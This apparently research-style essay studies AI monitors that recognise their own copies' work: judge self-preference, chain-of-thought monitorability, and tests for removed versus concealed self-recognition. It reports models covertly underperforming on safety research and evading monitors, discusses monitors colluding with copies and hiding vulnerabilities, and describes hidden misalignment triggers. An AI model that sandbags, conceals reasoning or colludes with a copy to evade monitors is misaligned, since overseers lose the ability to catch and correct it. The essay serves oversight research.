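Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, altered the text the judge models read and left the models themselves unchanged. The five judges were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3. Each answered multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 4,200 words from the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY, and gave a short reason for its choice. It then judged its own answer against another model's. The researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was right, and discarded verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the two answers.

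The harmful cases were those where the judge's own answer was wrong. In these cases, judges were much more likely to prefer an answer that they also identified as their own (correlation 0.63). The researchers then had Llama 3.3 70B replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. This reduced recognition, particularly in the stronger judges, and made all five judges more accurate in the harmful cases. Four additional judges showed the same pattern:

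| Judge | Accuracy in harmful cases, before → after | Recognition of own answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

The synonyms don't seem to have worked by making the answers worse. Human raters found the original and altered versions equally good, and the judges reacted less to the same changes when neither answer was their own. However, the changes in recognition were small. Mistral improved the most as a judge, but its recognition score fell by only about one percentage point and, taken at face value, moved further from the 50% expected by chance.

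Predictability could explain these results at least as well as self-recognition. Swapping in a synonym makes a judge's own answer less predictable to that judge. The comparison with other judges can't show whether this or a loss of recognition caused the results, because a judge's own text is normally both predictable and recognisable to it.

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether. They had the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer so that both answers would read like the judge's own. They didn't test altering both answers. They expected recognition and harmful self-preference to fall further, but both increased. They attribute this to the judge relying on opinion when it can no longer use style. In the harmful cases, the two answers choose different options, so the judge can identify its own as the one it agrees with.

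This result suggests that recognition works at several levels of meaning. Synonyms can disturb a superficial cue such as word choice, but any paraphrase that preserves the meaning also preserves a deeper cue, the claim that the answer makes. The result also counts against predictability as the whole explanation, because putting an answer in the judge's own words should have made the judge favor it *more*.

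If the judge relies on opinion, that explains why recognition would survive the paraphrase, but not fully why it would increase, since the judge could already see both opinions. Perhaps the competitor's style had been leading the judge to mistake the competitor's text for its own, as good writing did in the experiments by Davidson and colleagues. Or the judge may have written a less convincing version of an argument it disagreed with. The human check on quality covered only synonyms, so it can't rule this out.

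To compare the two levels, the researchers paired the judge's option with the competitor's reason, and vice versa. The three stronger judges were more likely to choose the competitor's correct option when it came with their own reason. For them, who wrote the argument sometimes mattered more than the opinion, although stronger models may also write better reasons. The weaker judges became less accurate after the swap.

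A judge that agrees with an answer is not necessarily favouring itself, as the research on hard questions showed. Mahbub and Feng conclude that removing self-preference completely would require a judge to decide without using its beliefs about what is correct. A monitor that did this would not be useful.

The method also worked on short programming problems, where another model restyled the judge's code without changing its output. In harmful cases against GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, again without a loss of recognition, which stayed at about 14%. There were probably only about 22 such cases, judging by the percentages.

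### How well models infer authorship

A monitor that reasons about authorship can reach the wrong answer. In *Style, Not Self*, GPT-5.3-Codex, a reasoning model from OpenAI, saw pairs of code samples, one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and correctly picked out Claude's only 7.8% of the time. It could clearly tell the two styles apart, but it usually attributed them to the wrong models.

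The likely reason is a sensible but false belief that Claude's code would contain docstrings, which are explanatory notes. Another Claude model, Haiku 4.5, put them in 98% of its solutions, but Opus 4.6 put them in only 7 of 257. GPT-5.3-Codex usually attributed the documented code to Claude. It may instead have done so because it assigned the more polished code to the model it considered stronger. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

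Stripping out comments, docstrings and type hints, and renaming local variables, removed most of the cues the models used. GPT-5's accuracy at picking its own code over Grok 4 Fast's fell from 82% to 45%, while the programs still passed the same tests. But a simple trained classifier could still pick out GPT-5's code 94% of the time, so the code still contained evidence of authorship that GPT-5 didn't use when asked for an immediate choice.

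These programs averaged only 7 to 20 lines, much less than a monitor normally reads. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that a monitor could already realistically infer authorship from style in longer prose, and this may become possible for code.

### Reading the inference as it is made

If a monitor has to reason in writing to identify a copy of itself, its overseer may be able to read that conclusion and discard the monitor's verdict. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. In March 2026, OpenAI still considered it good news that models struggled to control their written reasoning, as shown by the title of its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

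How much of the inference an overseer could see would depend on how the monitor made it. Comparing the work with the monitor's own solution takes many steps, so some of them would probably appear in writing. But they would look like careful reviewing unless the monitor also stated its conclusion about the author. An assumption about deployment requires no steps, and the monitor might never mention it.

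Models often leave things that influenced them out of their written reasoning. Exame describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava complicates this result, because a hint can visibly shape the written steps without the model mentioning it. If self-recognition worked the same way, an overseer would have to infer from the pattern of the reasoning that the monitor had recognized a copy of itself.

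The outlook has since worsened. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could control its chain of thought better and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected.

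OpenAI stressed that these findings came mostly from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages in reasoning that looked ordinary, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. So the results show what Astra can do when instructed, but are much weaker evidence of what it would do unprompted.

In tests on chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra sometimes wrote much less when told that someone was monitoring its reasoning.

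There is also evidence from ordinary work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra sometimes did poor work on safety research, for example by abandoning solutions that worked. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag it. An OpenAI researcher said they had no evidence of a strategy. Still, a preference can evidently change a model's work without appearing in the reasoning an overseer reads.

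In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect more capable models to become harder to monitor in this way. They found that base models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase control over what a model writes. Later versions of a monitor that must now write out a comparison might therefore make it without writing anything down.

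At scale, another language model would usually also have to read the monitor's reasoning. In an AISI simulation described by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. When it also received GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning, it missed 51%. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain why GPT-6.2 Astra missed more violations with the reasoning, so the result may not be typical. But a plausible explanation from a closely related model could mislead a second monitor as well as the first.

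An overseer who finds a sentence such as "this looks like my own code" in the monitor's reasoning can send the case to a different model. Training the monitor not to write such sentences would be a mistake, because the monitor could still infer that it wrote the code without saying so.

### Suppression followed by reasoning

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that suppresses a monitor's self-recognition and then varies how much the monitor is allowed to reason. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* comes closest. In that study, researchers edited eight directions per layer that distinguished a message in the assistant's role from the same message in the user's. The rate at which models claimed the assistant's message as their own fell to 0.07 or less in all seven set-ups, some of which allowed reasoning.

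Reasoning didn't restore the claims, but the models had very little evidence to reason from. The messages were short, neutral descriptions that the models hadn't written, so they contained no familiar style or mistakes. The result shows that reasoning doesn't automatically undo an edit, but not whether it could do so with a real piece of code.

In one control, the researchers removed an empty reasoning section that Qwen3.8 27B's software normally adds to the assistant's messages. Without reasoning, the rate at which the model claimed these messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10, but with reasoning it was still 0.63. The model probably didn't work out the answer from scratch, because in the reasoning mode the internal distinction between roles survived at 51 of 64 layers while the model read the message, before it had written any reasoning.

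A direct test could use an open reasoning model as the monitor and give it code written by a copy of itself and by several other models. The researcher would suppress self-recognition in one version of the monitor by erasure and in another by training on random labels, and would leave a third unchanged. Each version would judge authorship and rate the code with no reasoning, with a few hundred tokens of reasoning, and with several thousand. The researcher would have to keep applying the erasure while the model wrote its reasoning, because the model could otherwise rebuild the erased signal there.

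The result to look for is sensitivity that falls to zero without reasoning and rises again with it. To find out which route was responsible, the researcher could vary the materials:

- The prompt could say that the monitor reviews mostly copies, mostly other models, or equal numbers of each.
- Some pairs could contain the same solution in different wording, and others different solutions in similar wording.
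- Some of the broken code could contain mistakes that the monitor often makes itself, and some could contain mistakes typical of other models.

Longer reasoning may also help the monitor find faults, so its verdicts could improve even as it got better at identifying copies of itself. The researcher would therefore have to compare its ratings of equally bad work by different authors at each length of reasoning. The researcher could also give the monitor's written reasoning to an unrelated model and ask it who wrote the work being judged. This would show how much of the monitor's inference about authorship an overseer could have read.

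## Testing whether recognition was removed or only concealed

A monitor that does no better than chance on authorship questions may still be able to recognise its own text. The ability may be gone, leaving the monitor no better placed to recognise its text than a comparable model that never could. It may instead be present but unused, so that neither the monitor's answers nor its verdicts depend on who wrote the text. This does no harm now, but later training or a new prompt could bring the ability back into use. Finally, the monitor may still recognise its text and conceal this by answering authorship questions falsely, while using that recognition elsewhere, possibly already in its verdicts.

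*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes possessing a capability from exhibiting it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well on typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the capability itself, as a French–English dictionary would for translation. By this standard, a developer can't show that a monitor recognises its own text by giving it ten labelled samples of that text, because many models could use the samples to identify more of the monitor's writing.

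*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) sets a stricter standard for unlearning (training a model to lose particular knowledge). Under this standard, a fact is gone only if the weights would have been the same, apart from random variation, if the fact had been different. For example, a model that had lost the World Health Organization's founding date would have the same weights if the organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. Deeb and Roger limit this standard to facts that nobody could guess, and say that their test doesn't cover skills such as coding. Self-recognition is also a skill, so a developer has to judge whether it was removed by comparing the model with other models.

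Five tests help to tell the three states apart:

| Test | Removed | Unused | Concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship questions in several formats | Chance in all of them | Chance, unless a format brings the ability out | Chance wherever the monitor expects a test |
| Probes on activations | No better than on a model that never had the ability | Possibly better | Possibly better |
| Entropy gap between own and other text | Only what the text itself explains | May remain | May remain |
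| Relearning | As slow as in a control model | Faster | Faster |
| Verdicts on matched work | No leniency due to recognition | No leniency due to recognition | Leniency wherever the monitor doesn't expect a test |

### Asking in several formats

The easiest test is to measure the monitor's sensitivity with authorship questions in different formats. If the monitor can tell its own text from other text in even one format, it still has the ability. Scores at chance are evidence only about the formats the developer tried.

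A behaviour can depend heavily on how a question is framed, as research on emergent misalignment has found. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the trained model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions or to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a *fishing* trip were misaligned. It did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

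The researchers also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to at most 2.1% of the standard questions. The rate rose to 31.2% when the researchers instructed the model to format its answers as Python strings, which made the questions look more like the code it had trained on.

Repairing a model afterwards had a similar result. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It passed the standard test, but 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned when it received the formatting instruction. A developer would have to read about 730 answers given with that instruction to have a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned one. The repair did greatly lower the rate of misaligned answers, both with the instruction and without it.

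A trigger can also work through its wording instead of its meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fitted Hitler's biography, always under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the models almost never gave their name as Hitler without an instruction but nearly always did with the training instruction. Some often did so even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". If a developer suppresses self-recognition with examples that all contain the same instruction about authorship, the suppression may depend on similar wording in the prompt.

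*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* tested whether a model needs a mixture of good and bad examples to learn to separate the two, by training three families of models only on harmful examples with triggers. It concludes that triggers can confine the misbehaviour even without good examples for contrast.

These experiments concern misbehaviour, but a model's account of its own identity can also depend on format. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then asked it who it was. Its answers looked largely normal but became inconsistent when the researchers told it to respond as a Python string.

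The test formats should include single texts and pairs, prose and code, and both text in the assistant's messages and text quoted by the user. Some prompts should resemble the suppression training, and others should copy the monitor's real instructions. With ten independent formats and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, a monitor that can't recognize its own text would still appear to do so in at least one format about 40% of the time. The developer should therefore repeat any test that indicates recognition, using new texts.

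The target in every format is a chance-level score, not the lowest possible one. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measured how far the output probabilities of unlearned models differed from those of a model retrained without the unwanted data, with 0 meaning no difference. On a standard benchmark, methods that push a model away from the unwanted answers scored 0.7 to 1.2, while methods that try to restore the earlier probabilities scored about 0.1. A monitor that scores far below chance in a paired test has overshot the target, as the first group of methods did.

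### How small a residue matters

A monitor that picks its own text in 55% of pairs is barely better than guessing, and a small test will usually miss the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a developer needs

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780 pairs

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Showing the same pair in both orders helps cancel position bias but doesn't make it two independent pairs. Deeb and Roger used two sets of 157 questions and calculated a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points. That was precise enough for the large effects they found, but not to detect a residue of this size.

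The residue matters because a monitor may read many texts by the same agent. Suppose it judges each text correctly 55% of the time, its errors are independent, and it goes with the majority of its judgements. The number of correct judgements among 100 texts then averages 55, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 4.97. The majority is right if this number is above 50, which is about one standard deviation below the average:

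| Texts by one author | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 400 | 98% |

For even numbers of texts, the table counts a tie as half right. An accuracy of 55% in *pairs* is weaker evidence than 55% on single texts. Under the bell-curve model of sensitivity, it corresponds to about 53.5% on single texts, so the monitor needs about twice as many texts to do equally well.

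Real errors are also correlated. An agent's files in one session share a topic and a programming language, so something that misleads the monitor about one file may mislead it about the next. If the correlation between errors is only 0.05, 100 texts are only as informative as about 17 independent ones, and the 84% falls to 66%. That is still much better than 55%. A single long session may also contain several hundred messages and edits.

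### Reading the activations

A probe can check the monitor's activations for information about authorship without asking the monitor anything. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an edit to a small experimental model's weights stopped it from producing a secret it had memorised, but a probe still detected the secret with a perfect score of 1.000.

A probe can also miss information that remains in the model. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do badly on models treated with RMU, a method that disturbs a model's activations on text about a forbidden subject. Carefully written prompts can still extract the knowledge from those models. A probe measures only what the model computes for a given text, and the weights may contain information that this text doesn't bring out.

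*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes a way for a network to suppress a feature without removing it. Many networks use units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. Suppose a number s inside the monitor is 0.8 for its own text and 0.3 for other text, and a unit computes max(0, s − 1). The unit outputs zero for both, so a probe on its output can't distinguish the texts, but a probe on s can. If later training lowered the threshold from 1 to 0.5, the unit would respond to the monitor's own text again. In the paper's small networks, restoring a single stored number partly exposed a suppressed feature in this way. Stronger probes also detected traces that weaker ones missed, so a developer should try both linear and nonlinear probes at every layer. *Hidden not Deleted* doesn't claim that large language models suppress features like this.

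A probe for authorship, however, can succeed by detecting only style. Any model that understands a text represents its style, as the base version of Llama 3 8B did without recognising anything as its own. The developer therefore needs to train the same kind of probe on an unrelated model that reads the same texts. If both probes are right 90% of the time, the monitor's probe may have found only a difference in style. If the monitor's probe is clearly more accurate, the monitor represents something about its own text that the other model doesn't.

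Even if a probe succeeds, the monitor may not use the information the probe detects. *From Simulation to Enaction* found activations that closely tracked a model's entropy, but pushing the activations along that pattern barely changed the entropy. A successful probe can therefore help rule out removal, but it can't distinguish an unused ability from a concealed one.

The entropy gap is a more direct sign that authorship affects the monitor's processing. It can't settle the matter alone, because a copy's text might be easier for *every* model to predict. A developer could correct for this with an unrelated model that wrote neither set of texts:

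corrected gap = [H(other) − H(copy)] in the monitor − [H(other) − H(copy)] in the unrelated model

Suppose the monitor's average entropy is 0.60 nats on other text and 0.35 on the copy's text, while an unrelated model's is 0.60 and 0.50 on the same texts. Subtracting the unrelated model's gap of 0.10 from the monitor's gap of 0.25 leaves a corrected gap of 0.15 nats. If a gap persists after suppression, the monitor still processes the copy's text differently, even if it no longer identifies that text as its own. The gap could still reflect predictability rather than any representation of authorship.

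The developer also has to measure the gap in more than one place in the conversation. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-3 was more certain about its own text than about other models' text only when the text appeared in the assistant's messages. In a user's message, it was *less* certain about its own text. After preference training, it was more certain about its own text in both places. A monitor tested only on text quoted in a user's message could pass and still react to a copy's work in the assistant's messages.

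### Retraining the monitor

In a relearning test, the developer briefly trains the monitor to recognise its own text again and sees how quickly it improves. This can reveal knowledge that questioning the monitor misses. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that some models had lost nearly all their abilities after repeated unlearning. Clever prompts and worked examples did not restore those abilities, but retraining did, which shows that much of the knowledge had survived.

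Xu and colleagues used random labels, among other methods, to try to make a model with 6 billion parameters forget certain material. The model's accuracy on that material started at 78.9%. Random labels lowered it by less than five points, and another method lowered it to between 66% and 71%. After one round of training on the same material, both versions of the model were back at about 77%.

Deeb and Roger designed their test so that retraining couldn't teach the answers again. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a large set of independent facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Because the facts are independent, learning when a king took the throne doesn't help the model guess when a video game came out. If accuracy improves on the facts left out of retraining, those facts must still have been stored in the model. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models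 recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the model without unlearning had after the same retraining.

To check that the facts were independent, the researchers invented people with random birth years. A model that had never seen these people reached at most 31.2% accuracy after retraining, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers then taught another model the birth years and made it unlearn them. With two of the three unlearning methods, this model recovered less than 35% of the untreated model's accuracy. Guessing alone would count as a recovery of at least 25%, so these methods seem to have removed most of the information.

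It is unclear which case self-recognition resembles, because Llama 3 8B acquired it in post-training but represented the underlying difference in style before that.

### Why relearning needs a control

Deeb and Roger's design doesn't work for self-recognition, because the same rule answers every authorship question. A monitor that trains on 600 pairs learns what its own writing looks like and can apply this to the next 600. St. Amand and colleagues improved recognition in ordinary models with only about 80 examples, so a suppressed monitor that does well after 80 examples may have recovered an old ability or learned a new one.

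Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show how a control separates these explanations. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and an identical one, the "oracle", only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost the same outputs, even on Korean text. When they trained both on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the oracle in the same way, learned Korean at about the oracle's speed.

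The bilingual model's outputs perfectly imitated those of a model without Korean, but it relearned the language quickly enough to show that much of the ability remained. Fine-tuning a monitor to suppress self-recognition could likewise conceal the ability without fully removing it.

A monitor has no obvious oracle, because nobody can easily repeat its post-training without giving it self-recognition. One substitute is an unrelated model of similar strength, which learns to identify the copy's text from the same examples. Another is to have the suppressed monitor learn to identify a *third* model's text, chosen so that a simple classifier finds it about as distinctive as the copy's. The results might look like this:

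| Monitor | Examples needed to identify the copy's text | Examples needed to identify the third model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 0 | 200 |
| Ability removed | 200 | 200 |
| Ability unused or concealed | 20 | 200 |

These numbers are invented. What matters is the advantage that the copy's text has over the third model's, and whether suppression eliminates it.

The number of examples also matters. Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A single good example was often enough to unlock a model without the password on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information.

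Answers about authorship are equally short, so a relearning test with ten examples could easily miss a concealed ability. A test with several hundred is more likely to find one, but it also gives any model more chance to learn the task from scratch, so the control matters even more. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained small models with the lock from the start, and these took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later. None of their models actively resisted, and the lock was a simple rule, so real concealment could be harder to undo.

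The choice of retraining examples can also determine the result. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) retrained unlearned models on text that shared either the topic or the sentence structure of the forgotten material. In one comparison, text on the same topic restored nothing even after many steps, while text with a similar structure restored the forgotten words after a few. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* reports a similar contrast. Training directly on the secret restored it in one step, compared with two for the unedited model, but fifty steps on related text without the secret left the secret's probability below 0.3%. A developer who retrains a monitor on general essays about AI writing might therefore wrongly conclude that its self-recognition is gone.

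A higher score after retraining may reflect general repair of the model rather than recovery of the suppressed ability. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model that unlearning had damaged so badly that its general accuracy was only 26%. Retraining partly repaired the whole model, raising its general accuracy to 55% and its score on the forgotten subject by about 17 points. Measuring an unrelated skill before and after retraining would reveal this kind of repair in a monitor. In the same paper, the methods that looked best before retraining tended to show the most recovery afterwards, so the version of a monitor with the lowest authorship score isn't necessarily the safest choice.

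A monitor can also relearn more slowly than its control. In single runs with image generators, *UNO* (2025) found that unlearned models recovered handwritten digits less than a model retrained without them did, but recovered faces more. Slow relearning may mean the method has made retraining harder without removing the ability. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a method designed to do well on this test. It changes minor components of a model's activations, because retraining quickly reverses changes to the dominant ones. Such a method may remove more of the ability, but a developer who chose it for its relearning score would need other evidence of removal. Deeb and Roger tested one method that aims to make retraining difficult, and recovered the knowledge after trying many learning rates and training lengths.

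Steering or erasure applied while a model runs leaves its weights unchanged, as *K-Bench* (2026) notes, so self-recognition is still in the weights and returns when the developer switches the method off. The relearning test therefore can't show whether the ability was removed. The developer can still retrain the monitor with the intervention switched on, and fast recovery would then show that the monitor can easily work around it.

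If a monitor fails the relearning test, a method from Lee and colleagues may help. They trained a new model from random weights to imitate an unlearned one, and the new model resisted relearning much better. Another version starts from the unlearned model's weights, partly scrambled, and at its strongest setting used 60% to 80% of the compute of full retraining. However, imitation could give the new monitor some self-recognition, because it would learn to write like the old one, and ordinary training on an assistant's answers was enough to give OLMo-3 some implicit recognition.

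### Comparing the verdicts

The last test compares the monitor's verdicts on a copy's bad work with its verdicts on matched work by another model, regardless of whether the monitor can recognize the copy. If the monitor is more lenient towards the copy, the suppression has not solved the problem, although the leniency may have a cause other than self-recognition. If it is equally strict, that is the most useful result in the battery, because judging work is the monitor's job.

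Detecting a small difference again requires a large test. Suppose the difference in score between two matched pieces of work has a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average leniency of 0.2 points, the developer needs (2.8 × 2 / 0.2)², or about 780 matched pairs, where 2.8 is the sum of the same 1.96 and 0.84 as before.

A colluding monitor could still pass if it can tell the test from real work, much as the models trained on poisoned fish recipes behaved well until a question mentioned the sea. To reduce this problem, a developer can take recorded agent sessions and replace one harmful step with an equally harmful step by another model. The rest of the session, including the tools, file names and instructions, stays the same. The replacement has to fit the session, because an obvious break in style would make the monitor suspicious.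 The developer should also report results for each kind of session separately, because in some experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the average hid rises and falls in misaligned answers to individual questions.

### What a developer could claim

Suppose a monitor passes every test and picks its own text in 390 of 780 pairs. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 46.5% to 53.5%. The developer can claim that the monitor's accuracy is probably within this range in the format tested, but not that the monitor has no ability to recognise its text.

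The upper end corresponds to about 52.5% accuracy on single texts, which is enough that a monitor could identify the author 94% of the time over 1,000 independent texts by the same author. With about 9,600 pairs, the developer could narrow the interval to between 49% and 51%, and that 94% figure would fall to about 67%.

However many pairs a developer tests, the intervals only describe the monitor's behaviour on texts and prompts like those in the tests. A monitor that conceals its recognition would behave differently elsewhere, so a justified claim would state the test conditions. For example, the developer could say that this version of the monitor identified its own text in at most 53.5% of pairs in each of ten listed formats, relearned the ability no faster than the control with up to 500 examples, and favoured a copy's work by less than 0.2 points in recorded sessions.

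## What a monitor loses when it no longer knows itself

A monitor could pass every test for suppression and still be worse at its job than before. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists what determines whether a monitor catches harmful behaviour: its capability, its freedom from collusion with the model it watches, and its resistance to biased reasoning in the text it reads. Suppressing self-recognition might make collusion harder but also make the monitor less capable, by removing knowledge that helps it anticipate attacks by a copy of itself or by making it a less reliable source of information about itself.

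### Whether self-recognition can go alone

Self-recognition is easy to confuse with self-prediction, which is a model's ability to say what it would do in a described situation, and with situational awareness, which is its knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in. A monitor that knows it is a Claude model reviewing code for a bank has some situational awareness, even if it can't predict how it would have written the code or recognize whether a copy of itself wrote it.

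A model can lose one of these abilities and keep another. After training on bad medical advice, the Qwen model studied by Tagade and colleagues could still give its name but could hardly pick out its own text. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour and then gave them other tests of self-knowledge. The models improved consistently on only one task, which closely resembled the training. That result is limited evidence that one ability can be lost without the others, because abilities that don't improve together might still decline together.

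It is harder to remove self-recognition thoroughly without damaging self-prediction. A monitor that reasons can identify a copy's work by comparing it with what it would have written itself, and this comparison becomes more reliable as the monitor gets better at predicting itself. To prevent this, a developer must damage the monitor's self-prediction or stop the monitor from using it for this comparison. A narrower method that removes only immediate recognition does less damage, but the monitor can still identify a copy's work by reasoning.

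Some methods may affect self-prediction by accident. Steering can change a model's wider notion of itself, and fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, so the monitor is no longer an exact copy of the agent. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by training the model on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although it had seen no examples of predictions about the new behaviour. But a monitor needs to predict the agent, which still behaves as the monitor did before the fine-tuning. If the training changes the monitor a lot, better self-knowledge could make it worse at predicting the agent.

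### Knowing how one would attack

An agent that wants to slip a security hole into a program has to decide where to hide it. A copy of that agent, working as its monitor, could ask itself where it would hide such a hole and look there first. For suppression to cost the monitor this advantage, all of the following have to be true:

- The monitor can predict how it would attack.
- The agent attacks in the same way, although it has different instructions and a different task.
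- The monitor predicts these attacks better than an equally capable model from another family would.
- The monitor needs to recognise the agent's work as a copy's in order to use the prediction.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a monitor has time to check only one part of a program thoroughly. A copy of the monitor hides security holes in the error handling 60% of the time and in the login code 10% of the time, and another model does the reverse. If the monitor can identify the program's author, it checks the right part and finds 60% of the holes. If it can't, and both authors are equally likely, it finds only 35%, whichever part it checks.

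But a monitor that simply assumes it is watching a copy checks the error handling every time. If the assumption is right, the monitor still finds 60% of the holes, so suppression hasn't weakened it. The assumption therefore limits both the benefit and the harm a developer can get from suppression.

### How well models predict themselves

Binder and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model can know things about its own behaviour that other models don't. They asked models to predict simple properties of their own answers to a prompt, such as the second character, whether the answer would be an even number, or whether it would favour the wealth-seeking option. The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then ran the same model on the prompt to check its prediction.

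Untrained models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt that the training had not included. They also trained other models on the *same* examples, so that each model had a rival with the same information about it:

| Model whose behaviour is the target | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
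|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicts its own behavior better than the other model does, so the advantage can't be due to one model being more capable. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate its answer internally and then identify the property it was asked to predict.

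This explanation would also account for the limits of the models' self-prediction. The models did no better than the baseline when the answer was long, for example when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write. An attack by an agent is usually much longer than a film review. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give up an answer when a user questioned it. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o 76.5%.

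Later work disputes how the models do it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two models differ, without access to its own internal states. Lindsey describes research in which models were better at predicting similar models but had no extra advantage in predicting themselves. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that, on the tasks tested, a simple predictor matched the accuracy of the models' self-reports using only the numerical representation of the input before the model had processed it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence mixed.

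For a monitor, it doesn't matter much whether the advantage comes from introspection or similarity, because a monitor has no access to what was happening inside the agent. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) distinguishes a model that reports on a sentence it has just generated from one that sees only the prompt and the sentence, even if the same model wrote it. A monitor in a new conversation is in the second position. If similarity is enough, the monitor can still predict a copy of itself well, but a close relative of the agent could monitor it almost as well as a copy could.

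The more serious challenge is that the advantage may not exist for the kind of behaviour a monitor looks for. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested models' predictions of their own behaviour on nine sets of tests, covering behaviours such as cheating to get a reward, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent. Each set contained many conditions. In the test of giving in to pressure, for instance, each condition was a school or university subject, and the model had to predict how often it would abandon a correct answer in that subject. The study then measured the correlation between predicted and actual rates.

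| What they asked about | Information given | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| AI agents in general | A description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself | The exact test questions | 0.35 |

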